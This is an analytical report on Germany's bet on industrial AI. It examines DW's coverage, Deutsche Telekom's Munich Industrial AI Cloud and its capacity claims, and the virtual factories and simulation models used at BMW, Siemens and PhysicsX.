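# Industrial AI as Germany's strategy to compete with the United States and China

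## What Deutsche Welle reported and the terms it uses

Industrial AI is artificial intelligence used to design, simulate, run or inspect physical products, machines and factories. Germany's government and several of its largest manufacturers have made it central to their plans for competing with the United States and China, whose companies lead in chatbots and other general-purpose systems. In February 2026 Deutsche Telekom, the country's largest telecommunications company, opened the Industrial AI Cloud, a data centre in Munich for this kind of work. On 24 February Nik Martin, a business reporter at the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), used the opening to describe the wider plan and its weak points in *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026).

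### Martin's argument

Martin starts with the data centre, which he presents as a way to cut German reliance on American providers of high-performance computing. Deutsche Telekom built it mainly for carmakers, machine builders and robotics firms. Martin infers from these customers that Germany's strategy is to apply AI to manufacturing, which it knows, and leave consumer products to the United States and China, which are far ahead in them. Antonio Krüger, a computer scientist Martin interviewed, thinks smaller models and German firms' data give the country a chance to catch up without gambling on an American or Chinese scale.

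The article then presents "trustworthy AI" as a selling point. The EU's AI Act, a law that puts the strictest duties on the riskiest uses, has a reputation for slowing innovation. Martin reports the hope that manufacturers will benefit from it, because clear and enforceable rules tell them what a safe system has to do. Three months earlier, in DW's *Germany's industrial titans embrace the AI age* (2025), he had listed the same law among the hurdles, citing critics who found it vague and overly complex. Neither article names a customer who chose a German system because of the Act. Krüger makes the narrower, more defensible claim that companies will hand over their data only to an infrastructure they trust.

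Martin cites corporate investment in factory software and quality control, chiefly by Siemens and Bosch, as a sign of commitment. He also cites an Economy Ministry forecast that AI in industry could add at least a percentage point to annual growth. The article then turns to Germany's difficulties. Ishansh Gupta of BMW told him that German firms try to perfect their AI products before release, while American and Chinese firms ship imperfect versions and learn from users. German projects often stall at the pilot stage. Exports to China have dropped to their lowest level in a decade, and Chinese manufacturers are putting pressure on German ones in other markets too. Martin contrasts these problems with Chancellor Friedrich Merz's High-Tech Agenda, which promises €18 billion in funding before 2029.

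The article ends with Krüger, who is less hopeful than in his earlier remarks. He said industrial production will still play a big role over the next five to ten years but will not be the most important sector, and that Germany needs to move slowly towards services, especially digital ones. This is an odd ending given the article's headline. In Krüger's view, industrial AI is well worth having but does not settle what the German economy will depend on. One of the article's sub-headings mentions only the hope of delaying China's advance.

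The article reports the opening of the data centre, the fall in exports and the government's funding promise, all of which are matters of record. Deutsche Telekom is the only source for the claims that customers already use more than a third of the centre's capacity and that it could serve an AI assistant to all 450 million EU citizens at once. The remaining claims are forecasts. One is the ministry's growth figure, though Martin does not explain how it was calculated. Another is Krüger's estimate of five to ten years. Gupta expects industrial AI to mature once models can handle causes as well as correlations, which unnamed industry watchers say is up to five years away.

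Both interviewees know the technology through their work. Krüger is chief executive and scientific director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and a professor at Saarland University. His field is human-machine interaction, according to the DFKI profile *Antonio Krüger*. He is well placed to judge what specialised models can do, but on manufacturing's future share of the economy he is only an informed observer. Martin introduces Gupta as BMW's lead for AI and digitalisation. The notes to an undated theCUBE Research podcast, *Create Resilient Supply Chains with Causal AI*, describe his role more narrowly as lead data scientist for quality management and mention his doctorate in causal AI. He has therefore worked on the kind of model he expects to make the difference, so his view is informed but perhaps slightly biased.

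### Models, chips and the kinds of AI

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train a model to catch bad welds, for example, a factory's engineers collect tens of thousands of photographs of welds that inspectors have marked good or bad. They put a photograph through the model, compare the output with the inspector's mark, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this until the model does well on photographs they had held back from training, and then they freeze the parameters. Running the model means putting a new photograph through it with the parameters frozen and reading the output.

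Training an AI model is a large upfront cost, but for a busy service the small cost of each use can add up to more. A model can also be trained in one country and run in another. If a developer trains a model in California or Hangzhou and releases it as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, a firm in Stuttgart can run it on a computer in Germany.

Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does thousands of multiplications at once. Engineers designed it for computer graphics, and it turned out to suit AI. The Munich data centre has nearly 10,000 GPUs from the American company Nvidia.

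A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which developers train mostly on text and use in chatbots. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose foundation models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. A specialised model is usually smaller and serves one domain, such as machine control or fluid simulation.

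The case for specialised models is clearest in engineering. Forsdick (2026), in *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*, interviewed Peter Koerte, who runs the Smart Infrastructure division of Siemens. Koerte objects that words are imprecise and that a made-up calculation in a machine design causes real trouble, so Siemens is developing a model on manufacturing and engineering data. He even claims that language models do not work in engineering and production. That claim needs more support than his word, because he is selling the alternative and general models improve quickly.

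The categories of specialised and foundation models also overlap, since a specialised model can be built on a foundation model. On 19 October 2026, two German ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for German industry. The government described specialised, open models that would build on Nemotron and Cosmos, two of Nvidia's model families, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026). The German models would therefore depend on American foundation models. The announcements gave no budget or timetable.

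German officials also use the term physical AI, but not always with the same meaning. In a speech at the Digital Summit in Berlin, covered by Euronews' *Wirtschaftsministerin* (2026), Economy Minister Katherina Reiche used it to mean AI that companies connect with machines, robots and production processes, which includes most industrial AI. A narrower and more useful sense covers only industrial AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, chiefly through robots and vehicles. In this sense, a robot arm that notices a crooked part and changes its grip is both industrial and physical AI, while a program that predicts the airflow around a car door is only industrial AI.

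In a white paper, Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, describes physical AI as a whole system that creates value only when motors and mechanics, sensors, models, software, data flows and safe operating procedures work together. Germans understandably like this description because the country already has companies that build several of these parts, but the system won't work if any part is missing.

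DW's introduction to the February article mentions "virtual factories", a term related to the digital twin. A digital twin is a computer model of a machine, a production line or a whole factory that is continually updated with data from the real one. Engineers can test a change on the twin before stopping a real line to make it.

### Mittelstand and sovereignty

Mittelstand is the German name for the country's small and medium-sized companies, many of which make a single specialised product. Krüger's hopes rest largely on their records of production, logistics and machine behaviour, which go back more than a decade. No single company holds all of these records, and each has reasons to keep its own private, which is why trust comes up so often in the discussion.

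Digital sovereignty means being able to run and control digital systems without needing the consent of a foreign company or state. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich told Nicolas Martin, another DW journalist, that nobody knows how the big technology companies will behave, and that sovereignty will be crucial if they restrict access. He thought Germany should keep working on foundation models but did not have to build an AI that outperforms all others.

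Koerte told Forsdick that there is no sovereignty in America, China or Europe. If sovereignty means making everything at home, he is surely right. The EU, for example, gets 80 percent of its digital infrastructure and services from outside. But sovereignty comes in degrees, and a more practical test is who could switch off a given system or refuse to deliver more parts for it. In Munich, a German company runs a data centre on German soil with American chips, so the answer differs between layers of the system.

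### Why a country would choose a field of AI

The case against a government trying to be good at AI in general is mostly about money. Forsdick cites Stanford University figures showing that private investment in AI in the United States was nearly fourteen times Europe's in 2025, and the most capable general models come from the places with the most to spend. A smaller competitor does better to look for a field where it has something that money cannot quickly buy. For Germany, the candidates are factory data, engineers who understand the machines, and nearby customers who need the product.

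In August 2026, Reiche said of large language models that "we probably won't win the race", but that Germany was very well placed to make machines and factories smarter. The country-information site deutschland.de published her remarks in *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026). A month earlier, she had given the Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of policymakers, companies and researchers, a new focus on AI. The aim is to make AI applications a standard part of industry by 2030, the same site reported in *Reiche* (2026).

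The choice predates both this government and the Munich data centre. DW's *Germany's AI strategy* (2024) reported that in October 2024, under Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the pillars of the national plan were trustworthy technology, industrial data and European cooperation. The choice may be sensible even if, as a cynic would say, Germany has been making a virtue of necessity for some years.

The strategy carries two risks. A general model might become good enough at engineering to make the specialised ones unnecessary, and Germany would then have prepared for a market that no longer existed. Tying AI to manufacturing also makes its success depend on how well manufacturing does, and Krüger's closing doubt applies to this second risk.

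### The Trumpet's commentary

On 25 February, a day after Martin's article appeared, the American magazine The Trumpet published *Industrial AI*, the first direct commentary on it. Martin's headline was originally a question about whether industrial AI was Germany's best chance to take on the US and China. The Trumpet's headline called it Germany's strategy to take the lead. Its writer repeats Krüger's praise of specialised models but omits the fall in exports and Krüger's doubt about industry.

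The Philadelphia Church of God, a small church based in Oklahoma, publishes The Trumpet free of charge, funded by members' tithes. The magazine judges the news solely by Bible prophecy and says in *Get to know the Philadelphia Trumpet* that it has forecast a strong, united Europe under German leadership for at least thirty years. This is why the commentary names Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a former German economics and defence minister whom Martin's article does not mention. In *The Unknown Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the magazine's editor, Flurry (2024), wrote that Guttenberg may be a European "strongman" foretold in the Book of Daniel. Guttenberg's own remark, from a 2019 television interview, is ordinary. He said that Europe's established industry would gain a new kind of power once it connected with the new technologies.

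A publication with such expectations can still be right about data centres, but the reasoning here is flawed. The writer takes Gupta's remark that German firms perfect their products while others ship early as evidence that Germany may already have the capacity to expand its AI computing power rapidly. Gupta was talking about when companies release products. Computing power depends on chips, electricity, buildings and money, and a firm can be slow to release a product whether it has plenty of these or hardly any. At most, the remark suggests that some German companies have unreleased software. It also doesn't support the magazine's picture of Germany watching its rivals and learning from their mistakes. Gupta's point was that the rivals learn from their users, and that a firm that waits misses those lessons.

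Other evidence also counts against the conclusion. Euronews summed up Germany's position in November as having industrial knowledge but too little computing power. Krüger considers the slow development of infrastructure and ecosystems the biggest shortcoming, according to *Ahead of the Curve*, an article from the organisers of the Hannover Messe industrial trade fair. The magazine could have argued its case better by citing the speed of the Munich project, which took six months from planning to launch. But Deutsche Telekom modernised an existing building there and bought the chips from Nvidia, and Germany cannot repeat either step at will.

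The commentary also overstates the Munich centre's effect, saying it raises Germany's national computing capacity by 50 percent. Deutsche Telekom (2025) had claimed an increase of around 50 percent in computing power for AI, which is a much smaller base than all the computing in the country.

### Three views and what divides them

The Trumpet shares with Martin's more hopeful interviewees the assumption that industry is the right place for Germany to bet. Not everyone grants that, and there are broadly three positions:

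- Germany should build on its industrial strength, with specialised models and factory data that its rivals lack.
- Europe should build frontier models of its own as well, because a country that cannot train general models depends on those who can.
- German companies should adopt the best AI available from anywhere, because most of the gain goes to those who use the technology well, whoever made it.

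People who hold these views disagree about four matters of fact. The first is whether the American and Chinese lead in spending means Germany can afford to compete only in a specialised field, or is so large that the two countries will win in specialised fields too. The second is whether industrial data gives a lasting advantage or general models will soon work well without it. The third is whether German factories can adopt AI as fast as Chinese ones. The fourth is how much independence a German data centre provides while its chips come from an American supplier.

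## The Industrial AI Cloud in Munich

The data centre in Munich is the part of Germany's plan that is already operating and has paying customers. Almost all the figures about it come from Deutsche Telekom, and some are inconsistent with each other.

### From announcement to opening

In June 2025 Chancellor Merz met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the government announced that Nvidia and German partners would invest in computing for German industry. They aimed for at least 10,000 GPUs within nine months, according to *Germany wants to lead in AI*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. The state would be an "anchor customer", with public bodies pooling their demand for computing to give the operator some dependable business. Deutsche Telekom announced that it would run the data centre, sell its services and handle security, while Nvidia would provide the chips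 and their software.

Huang and Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, presented the project in Berlin on 4 November 2025, a date given in Deutsche Telekom's *Media kit Industrial AI Cloud*. By then it had a site in Munich and a price of about €1 billion. Telekom's publicity called it the world's first industrial AI cloud. On the day, Höttges more modestly said Telekom was "testing the waters" to see whether it could compete in the market for AI data centres, according to heise online's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich*.

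The centre opened in February 2026, a month after the date set in November but within the nine months originally planned. It had been announced eight months earlier, in June, so the six months Telekom advertises can only refer to the building work. According to heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*, customers had already rented the first servers when the centre opened, but the four server rooms were still far from complete.

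Speakers at the November event emphasized that private companies were paying for the project. That is true of the construction, but the state became a customer, much as the government had proposed in June. One of the first large contracts came from Leibniz University Hannover, a public university, for training the European language model Soofi.

### Who supplies what

Nvidia supplies the GPUs and much of the software that runs directly on them. The software includes Omniverse, for building and simulating 3D models of factories, and a scheduler that divides the GPUs among customers' jobs.

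Polarise, a German data-centre company, supplies the specialised building around the chips. Polarise (2025) said it would build and operate everything from the power supply to the server racks, which it would also design. heise online reported that Polarise also installs and operates the hardware. An industry directory, Data Center Map, lists the site as Polarise's own, under the name *Polarise AI Hub MUC*. Telekom's statement that it runs the centre therefore needs some qualification. Its IT subsidiary, T-Systems, runs the cloud service and deals with customers, while Polarise does at least a good part of the physical work.

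SAP, Germany's largest software company, provides a platform on which customers can build applications, along with its own business programs. It may be more valuable to Telekom as a way to win customers. Many German companies already keep their orders, stock and accounts in SAP software, and Huang joked in Berlin that everything runs on SAP. If those companies can reach the Munich GPUs through a system they already use, Telekom should find it easier to persuade them to sign up.

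Telekom and SAP call their joint offer to industry, public institutions and the security services the "Deutschland-Stack". T-Systems provides the lower layers, the data centre and the cloud platform, and SAP provides the layers that run on top of them. A municipal buyer could easily mistake the product for an official standard, because the federal government uses the same name for its programme to put public administration on open standards and free it from foreign providers. Kühn's press release for Telekom on the opening, *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, uses the name for the commercial product in the text but defines it as the government programme in the glossary.

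Siemens has put Simcenter, its engineering simulation software, on the Munich cloud so firms can rent the software and the GPUs together. Siemens is also a customer, using the centre for its own work. According to Deutsche Telekom, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch named Mercedes-Benz and the BMW Group at the November event as customers who could run complex vehicle simulations there.

### The building and the chips

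The centre is underground in Munich's Tucherpark, an office district from the 1960s. Builders gutted and refitted a former data centre of the bank HypoVereinsbank, which saved Telekom the years that a new building and grid connection can take. A weir on the Eisbach, a stream beside the site, allows the centre to draw water for cooling. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and Telekom plans to use this heat to warm the surrounding district. Telekom also says that all the electricity comes from renewable sources.

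More than a thousand servers hold the nearly 10,000 GPUs. Schindera's *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, a Telekom fact sheet from November 2025, lists around 20 petabytes of storage and 75 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, which robots from the Munich company Agile Robots helped to lay.

The GPUs are all from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but they are of two classes. T-Systems' sales leaflet *Ready to scale AI smarter?* (2025) identifies them as the DGX B200 and the RTX PRO 6000. A DGX B200 is a server with eight B200 chips, which have very fast memory and fast links to one another, so hundreds of them can work on one large model. The RTX PRO 6000 is a cheaper chip without those links. Its circuits for drawing realistic 3D scenes are useful for digital twins and for training robots in simulation. Telekom has not published how many it has of each, which makes most of its other figures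 hard to check.

Telekom calls the centre one of the largest AI factories in Europe. heise online estimated its power and cooling at 15 to 20 megawatts and counted it among the smaller AI data centres then planned in Germany. Both can be right, since Telekom compares it with centres already running and heise online with planned ones.

The claim that the Munich facility raised Germany's AI computing power by about 50 percent also depends on which computers are counted. If 10,000 GPUs were a 50 percent increase, the whole country had roughly 20,000 before. But JUPITER, the research supercomputer in Jülich, has about 24,000 by itself, so Telekom must have left out machines of that kind. The claim makes more sense in heise's version, which compares the facility with AI capacity that customers could book.

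### The claim about 450 million users

Telekom puts the centre's computing power at up to 0.5 exaFLOPS, or half a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. Kühn used this figure to claim that every EU citizen could use an assistant at once.

Shared equally among 450 million people, 0.5 exaFLOPS is about 1.1 billion operations per second for each person. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Each token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter (a parameter the model uses for that token). A small model with 8 billion active parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. Each person would get one token every 14 seconds, and a 300-word answer would take more than an hour and a half.

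So the claim is false if Telekom's own number is right. But that number is surprisingly low. It works out to 50 teraFLOPS (50 trillion operations a second) for each of the 10,000 GPUs, and these chips can do far more than that when they run a chatbot.

The explanation is precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact but lets the chip process many more of them per second. Scientists and engineers often run simulations with 64 bits, while a chatbot works well with 8 or even 4. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 37 teraFLOPS with 64 bits, about 75 with 32 bits, and about 9,000 with 4 bits. Telekom has not stated which precision it used, but its figure of 50 teraFLOPS is between the 64-bit and 32-bit speeds and far below the 4-bit speed.

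T-Systems also equates the centre with 2.3 million standard desktop computers on its web page for customers, *Industrial AI Cloud*. That works out at about 217 gigaFLOPS (billion operations a second) per computer, which is what an ordinary four-core desktop processor can do in 64-bit arithmetic. It looks as if someone calculated a figure suited to scientific computing, and someone else then used it for a claim about chatbots.

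At 4 bits the sum comes out very differently. The result depends on the unpublished mix of chips, so the table gives the two extremes, with Nvidia's rating of about 2,000 teraFLOPS for the RTX PRO 6000. (Nvidia's advertised 4-bit speeds are twice as high, because they assume that the chip can skip half of the parameters.)

| Assumption | Total speed | Operations a second per person | Tokens a second per person |
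|---|---|---|---|
| Telekom's published figure | 0.5 exaFLOPS | 1.1 billion | 0.07 |
| 4 bits, all chips RTX PRO 6000 | 20 exaFLOPS | 44 billion | 2.8 |
| 4 bits, all chips B200 | 90 exaFLOPS | 200 billion | 12.5 |

People read at about five tokens a second, so the claim could hold in theory with a small model and enough B200s, but not with a larger model. Soofi is planned to have around 100 billion parameters, and if it used all of them for every token, even the best case would drop to one token a second.

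These are also top speeds, and a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Memory capacity is the harder limit. With 450 million users, each GPU would have to hold 45,000 conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model of about this size, a short conversation of 1,000 tokens takes up roughly 130 megabytes, so 45,000 of them need nearly 6,000 gigabytes, while a B200 has about 180. Compression can shrink the conversations to a half or a quarter of their size, which is still far too large to fit.

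Telekom's claim would have been safe with "on the same day" instead of "at the same time", because even at 0.5 exaFLOPS the small model could give every EU citizen about fifteen 300-word answers a day. The number of citizens served is also an odd measure for a centre meant for carmakers and machine builders.

### Customers and what they do there

*Ausverkauft*, Bernhard's report on Telekom's November 2026 press conference, lists Siemens, Daimler Truck, Agile Robots, Currenta, Wandelbots, PhysicsX and Noxtua among the cloud's users at the time. Agile Robots trains a foundation model for robots that assemble and polish parts. Its chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, has said the model needs vast amounts of data and therefore immense computing power. PhysicsX sells AI that speeds up engineering simulation, and Wandelbots makes software for programming industrial robots. Currenta runs chemical parks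 in the Rhineland.

Some of the work has little to do with factories. Noxtua makes AI for lawyers, and Soofi is a language model. Perplexity, an American company with an AI search engine, also said at the launch event that it would use the centre to answer German users' questions inside Germany. Telekom needs to fill its servers and has no reason to turn such customers away, but "industrial" describes the centre's target market more accurately than its full range of users.

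The most concrete benefit reported so far is at Daimler Truck. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs T-Systems and sits on Telekom's board, said at the November press conference that testing new vehicle functions there used to take seven days and now takes less than one. This would be a real gain, because developers could try many more ideas in a month. But Abolhassan did not explain what kind of test he meant, how many GPUs it takes or what Daimler Truck used before. If the tests are simulations that can run in parallel, most of the gain comes from having many GPUs, which any large cloud provider could have supplied.

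Telekom also offers a German operator. Mario Trapp, a computer scientist at the Fraunhofer research organisation, thinks this builds the trust Krüger called for. GTAI, the federal agency that promotes Germany to foreign investors, quotes him. Telekom's customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck, which gives his view some support.

Mittelstand firms are harder to find in that list, which consists of large companies and young technology firms. Abolhassan said smaller manufacturers need advice because building an industrial application with a foundation model is not easy. T-Systems has 40 models ready in the Munich cloud and wants to guide these manufacturers through the work. Their participation matters because Krüger is counting on their data.

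### How full the centre is

The share of capacity in use rose from over a third in February to more than 60 percent by September, according to an investor news item, *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026). On 9 November, Abolhassan said the centre was sold out.

It is not clear what these are percentages of. If Telekom counted against the full 10,000 GPUs, customers had more than 3,300 of them in February. If it counted only the GPUs already installed, the number may have been far smaller, given the unfinished rooms that heise described. The rise in the percentage by September would then understate the growth in the number of GPUs customers had, because the total was growing too.

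The German news agency dpa reported on 9 November that the centre was already full shortly after it started (*Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München*, Ostfriesen-Zeitung). That is hard to reconcile with the September figure of 60 percent, seven months after the opening. Perhaps customers took each batch of servers as soon as Polarise had installed it, while Telekom kept measuring against the planned total. Or one report may describe reserved capacity and the other actual use, since a customer can reserve a GPU for a year and leave it idle every night. The September figure is more specific, and dpa's wording may be imprecise.

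Telekom decided to expand the cloud before it was full. Höttges announced in June that the number of processors would double from 10,000 to 20,000, according to *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich, Pushes for National German* on the regional news site osna.fm. The report of 60 percent came three months later. Höttges was presumably counting on contracts still under negotiation.

Abolhassan's remarks in November are more informative than the percentages because they do not flatter his product. He said that finding customers is the hard part. Money, land and even electricity are available, he said, but everyone who offers them asks whether he can earn the investment back and keep the machines busy. Accounts of Germany's position usually stress the shortage of computing power, but from the seller's side it seems that companies with a project ready to run on it are scarce too. Abolhassan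 also said that he had enough interested customers to fill six or seven more floors, though they have not signed anything.

He also said that buyers mainly want the "Blackwell" chips, and that the other class is harder to sell and takes more explaining. Since both classes are Blackwell chips, he presumably meant that the B200 sells well and the RTX PRO 6000 less so. This makes it a little doubtful that the centre as a whole is "sold out". It also bears on the strategy, because the RTX chips have special circuits for 3D scenes, and so for the virtual factories that featured so heavily in Telekom's publicity. The chips in demand suit large AI models of any kind.

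### The expansion of November 2026

On 9 November Höttges announced that Telekom would double the number of high-performance chips, raise the centre's power to 20 megawatts and spend just under €250 million. The new chips are Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said chips from the Dresden start-up Sparxity would follow at some point. The expansion will use up the remaining room at the Tucherpark. Höttges said Telekom was already planning a third step, but he has not committed to building one of the much larger AI gigafactories that the EU wants.

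The price of the second stage is puzzlingly low. The first stage cost about €1 billion for 10,000 GPUs, or €100,000 per GPU including the supporting infrastructure. If the second stage adds another 10,000, each will cost €25,000. Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so €25,000 would hardly pay for the chip, let alone a server.

Part of the answer must be that Telekom does not have to gut the building or lay the main cables and cooling pipes again. The two sums may also cover different things, since heise online described the €1 billion as an investment by Telekom and its partners, whereas the €250 million appears to be Telekom's alone. Polarise or others could also be paying for part of the expansion.

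Alternatively, Telekom may be adding far fewer than 10,000 chips. The site's directory entry lists its power as 15 megawatts, so an increase to 20 is only a third more. A DGX B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, or 1.8 for each of its eight GPUs. At that rate, 5 extra megawatts are enough for fewer than 3,000 chips. If the first stage had about 3,000 B200s and 7,000 of the cheaper RTX chips, then "doubling the high-performance chips" could mean adding 3,000 B300s, which would be consistent with both the spending and the added power.

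This is a guess, and two reports count against it. One is the June figure of 20,000. The other is Schilling's headline in *NVIDIA B300* that Telekom is expanding the centre by 20 megawatts, not to 20. An extra 20 megawatts would be enough for 10,000 new chips, but it would make the price even harder to explain, and Bernhard and dpa both write "to".

Nvidia made the B300 faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic and gave it more memory, but removed nearly all of its capacity for 64-bit arithmetic. Expanding with B300s will therefore help customers who train and run AI models much more than engineers whose simulations need high precision. Telekom has not disclosed how many B300s it has ordered or when Nvidia will deliver them.

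## How virtual factories, simulation models and robot fleets work

Germany's plans for industrial AI depend on three technologies. Planners use virtual factories to test a production line before they build it. Design engineers use simulation models to predict in seconds how a part will behave, and robot makers use data from a whole fleet to improve every robot in it. Nearly all the published results come from companies that sell or use the technology, and many are "up to" figures, which describe the best case.

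### BMW's virtual factory

A virtual factory is a digital twin of a whole plant. Planners start with a 3D model of the building, machines and conveyors. They add behaviour, such as how far a robot arm reaches, how long each station takes and how often it breaks down. Once the plant is running, they connect live data on orders, stock and machines.

Planners can check whether everything fits using geometry alone, but to predict how much a line will produce, they also need to model its behaviour, because average station times can mislead. Suppose two stations each independently need 50 seconds half the time and 70 seconds the other half, on a line that moves only when both have finished. Both finish within 50 seconds only a quarter of the time, so the line moves every 65 seconds on average. It makes about 55 cars an hour, rather than the 60 suggested by each station's average of 60 seconds.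 A real line has hundreds of stations, stores of parts between them and several car models, so planners simulate weeks of production and count the cars.

BMW has digital twins of more than 30 production sites, according to Schmerbeck's June 2025 company press release, *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory*. The twins combine data on buildings, equipment, logistics and vehicles with 3D simulations of manual work, in an application based on Nvidia's Omniverse.

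BMW's clearest result is for collision checks. Before a new model goes into production, planners have to make sure its body won't hit anything as it moves through the line. Workers used to guide a real body through by hand, often over several weekends, and sometimes had to empty and clean the dip tanks in the paint shop first. Now software moves and turns a virtual body through the line and flags every collision. BMW says this takes three days instead of almost four weeks. The figure comes from the company, but it is believable because it compares two ways of doing the same well-defined task. BMW expects to need the check often, with more than 40 new or updated vehicles due by 2027. Its claim that planning costs will fall by up to 30 percent is only a projection.

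The twin is most useful before a plant is built, when planners can still move a robot at almost no cost. BMW Group announced in 2023 that virtual production had begun at its new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, more than two years before real series production. According to Nvidia, planners used the twin for tasks such as fitting robots into tight spaces.

After that, the difficulty is keeping the twin accurate as the plant changes. Nvidia reports that each BMW planner makes an average of three changes a week. If 20 planners work on a plant and 2 percent of their changes never reach the twin, about 60 errors will build up in a year. Most will be harmless, but if a fitter hangs a cable tray ten centimetres lower and nobody records it, the software will approve a car body that hits the tray. Machines also change as they wear. A worn gripper may need an extra second per part, which would make the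 simulated output too high.

BMW combines construction data with 3D scans of the halls for its collision checks, presumably because the finished halls differ from the drawings. Schmerbeck doesn't mention how often BMW repeats the scans.

### Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen

Siemens wants software to act on the twin's results as well. In January 2026 Siemens and Nvidia announced an "industrial AI operating system", which combines Siemens' automation and simulation software with Nvidia's chips, models and software libraries. Its core is a loop that Siemens calls the "AI Brain", in which software continuously analyses a factory's digital twin, tests improvements on it and applies the ones that work on the shop floor.

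The companies chose Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, in northern Bavaria, as the first "fully AI-driven, adaptive" site, starting in 2026. About 1,000 people there make power electronics and automation equipment. The factory makes many variants in small numbers, which Machine Design's *Factory Tour* describes as the site's central challenge. Conventional automation works best when a machine repeats one job for years, so Erlangen is a fair test of whether AI can handle this kind of production better.

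By October, Siemens and Nvidia had presented two new applications there. One trains the camera system that inspects circuit boards. The boards keep changing, and staff had to teach the system by hand what a good board looks like for each new version. This took several hours and stopped production, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*, a dpa report. Software now uses the board's digital twin to produce photorealistic images of good and faulty boards, and engineers train the system on these images before a real board exists.

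Siemens says this reduces engineering effort by up to 85 percent and time to market by up to 40 percent. It also says that preparing an inspection used to take several weeks, while dpa reports several hours. These figures probably measure different things, since the weeks include waiting for a prototype and the hours cover only the teaching. It is unclear which figure Siemens used as its baseline, so the 85 percent could be a saving of hours or weeks.

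Siemens' announcement also leaves out how many faulty boards the system misses and how many good ones it rejects, which are the most important figures for an inspection system. A system trained on generated images could do worse than one trained on photographs. For example, if a supplier changes the colour of a component, the system may reject good boards until someone updates the twin.

The other application plans production. When new orders arrive, an AI agent (a program that carries out several steps by itself) draws up alternative schedules and shows planners how each would affect their targets. The planners test the proposals on a digital twin of the whole factory and then decide. Siemens says this "can enable" savings of up to 20 percent, which sounds more like an estimate of what is possible than a record of actual savings.

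Erlangen is not yet fully AI-driven. It uses more than 100 AI algorithms, but people still choose the production plan, and Siemens says more applications will follow in the coming months. The company is investing €500 million in the site and plans to expand it through 2030. Siemens board member Cedrik Neike told dpa that companies have so far been able to automate 30 or 40 percent of a factory and that AI makes 70 or 80 percent possible. He also puts the plant's annual productivity growth at 7 percent. Siemens has been testing digital technology there for more than a decade, so this growth is not evidence that two applications introduced only months ago are effective.

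Neither BMW nor Siemens has disclosed how much computing power these results required. A good workstation can handle many collision checks and production simulations, but rendering photorealistic images takes more computing power. If one GPU needs 10 seconds per image, 10,000 images take about 28 hours, while 100 GPUs finish them in about 17 minutes. The RTX chips in Munich are well suited to this rendering.

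A cloud can't scan a factory hall or correct the factory's records. It is also a poor place to control machines from, because some machines need a response within milliseconds and none should stop when the internet connection fails. Siemens' *Bringing AI to the physical world* lists a small data centre that the company sells for factories to install on site.

### How a simulation model learns physics

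To calculate the airflow around a car, conventional software divides the air into millions of cells. It applies the equations of fluid motion to each cell and repeats the calculation until the pressures and speeds in neighbouring cells are consistent. This can take hundreds of processors many hours. If a designer changes the mirrors, the software has to start again.

A simulation model, which engineers often call a surrogate, avoids most of that work. Engineers run the conventional software on about a thousand variants of the car, then train a neural network, a model built from layers of simple calculations, on the results. The network receives a shape as a set of points and predicts the air pressure and friction at each point. The engineers compare its prediction with the conventional result and adjust its parameters, much as with the photographs of welds. Adding up the pressure and friction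 over the whole surface gives the car's drag.

The trained network needs only seconds for a new shape because it estimates the answer from similar shapes it has learned from instead of solving the equations.

PhysicsX, one of the companies using the Munich cloud, builds such models. Two former Formula 1 engineers, Jacomo Corbo and Robin Tuluie, founded it in London, and its partners include Siemens and Audi. Dina (2026), in *PhysicsX raises $300M at $2.4bn for AI physics simulation*, reported that the company cuts simulation time from days to seconds. Subhani (2026), in *AI scale-up PhysicsX comes to Singapore with ambition to accelerate industrial innovation*, reported Corbo's claim that the models are more accurate than conventional simulation because PhysicsX adjusts them with real operating data.

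The speed claim is easy to believe because it follows from the method. The accuracy claim depends on the operating data. A network trained only on simulations copies their errors and adds some of its own, so it can be more accurate than the simulations only if engineers also train it on good measurements of real products. Corbo gave no error figures for Audi or any other customer. PhysicsX's $2.4 billion valuation shows that investors expect strong demand, but it is not evidence of accuracy.

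### Where the errors grow

A model can have a small average error on test designs and still make large errors in particular places. A model trained on saloon cars and then given a van will produce a smooth and convincing picture of the airflow, with no warning that it is inaccurate. Models also predict abrupt effects poorly. Air may follow a sloping rear window up to a certain angle and break away just beyond it, and a network trained on few examples near that angle tends to blur the change.

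Searching for the best design makes a model's errors matter more. Suppose 10,000 designs all have the same drag, and the model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The top-ranked design will appear nearly 4 percent better than average because of model error alone, and an engineer who chose it would gain nothing. Real errors are less independent, since similar designs share them, but the search will still favour designs whose drag the model underestimates.

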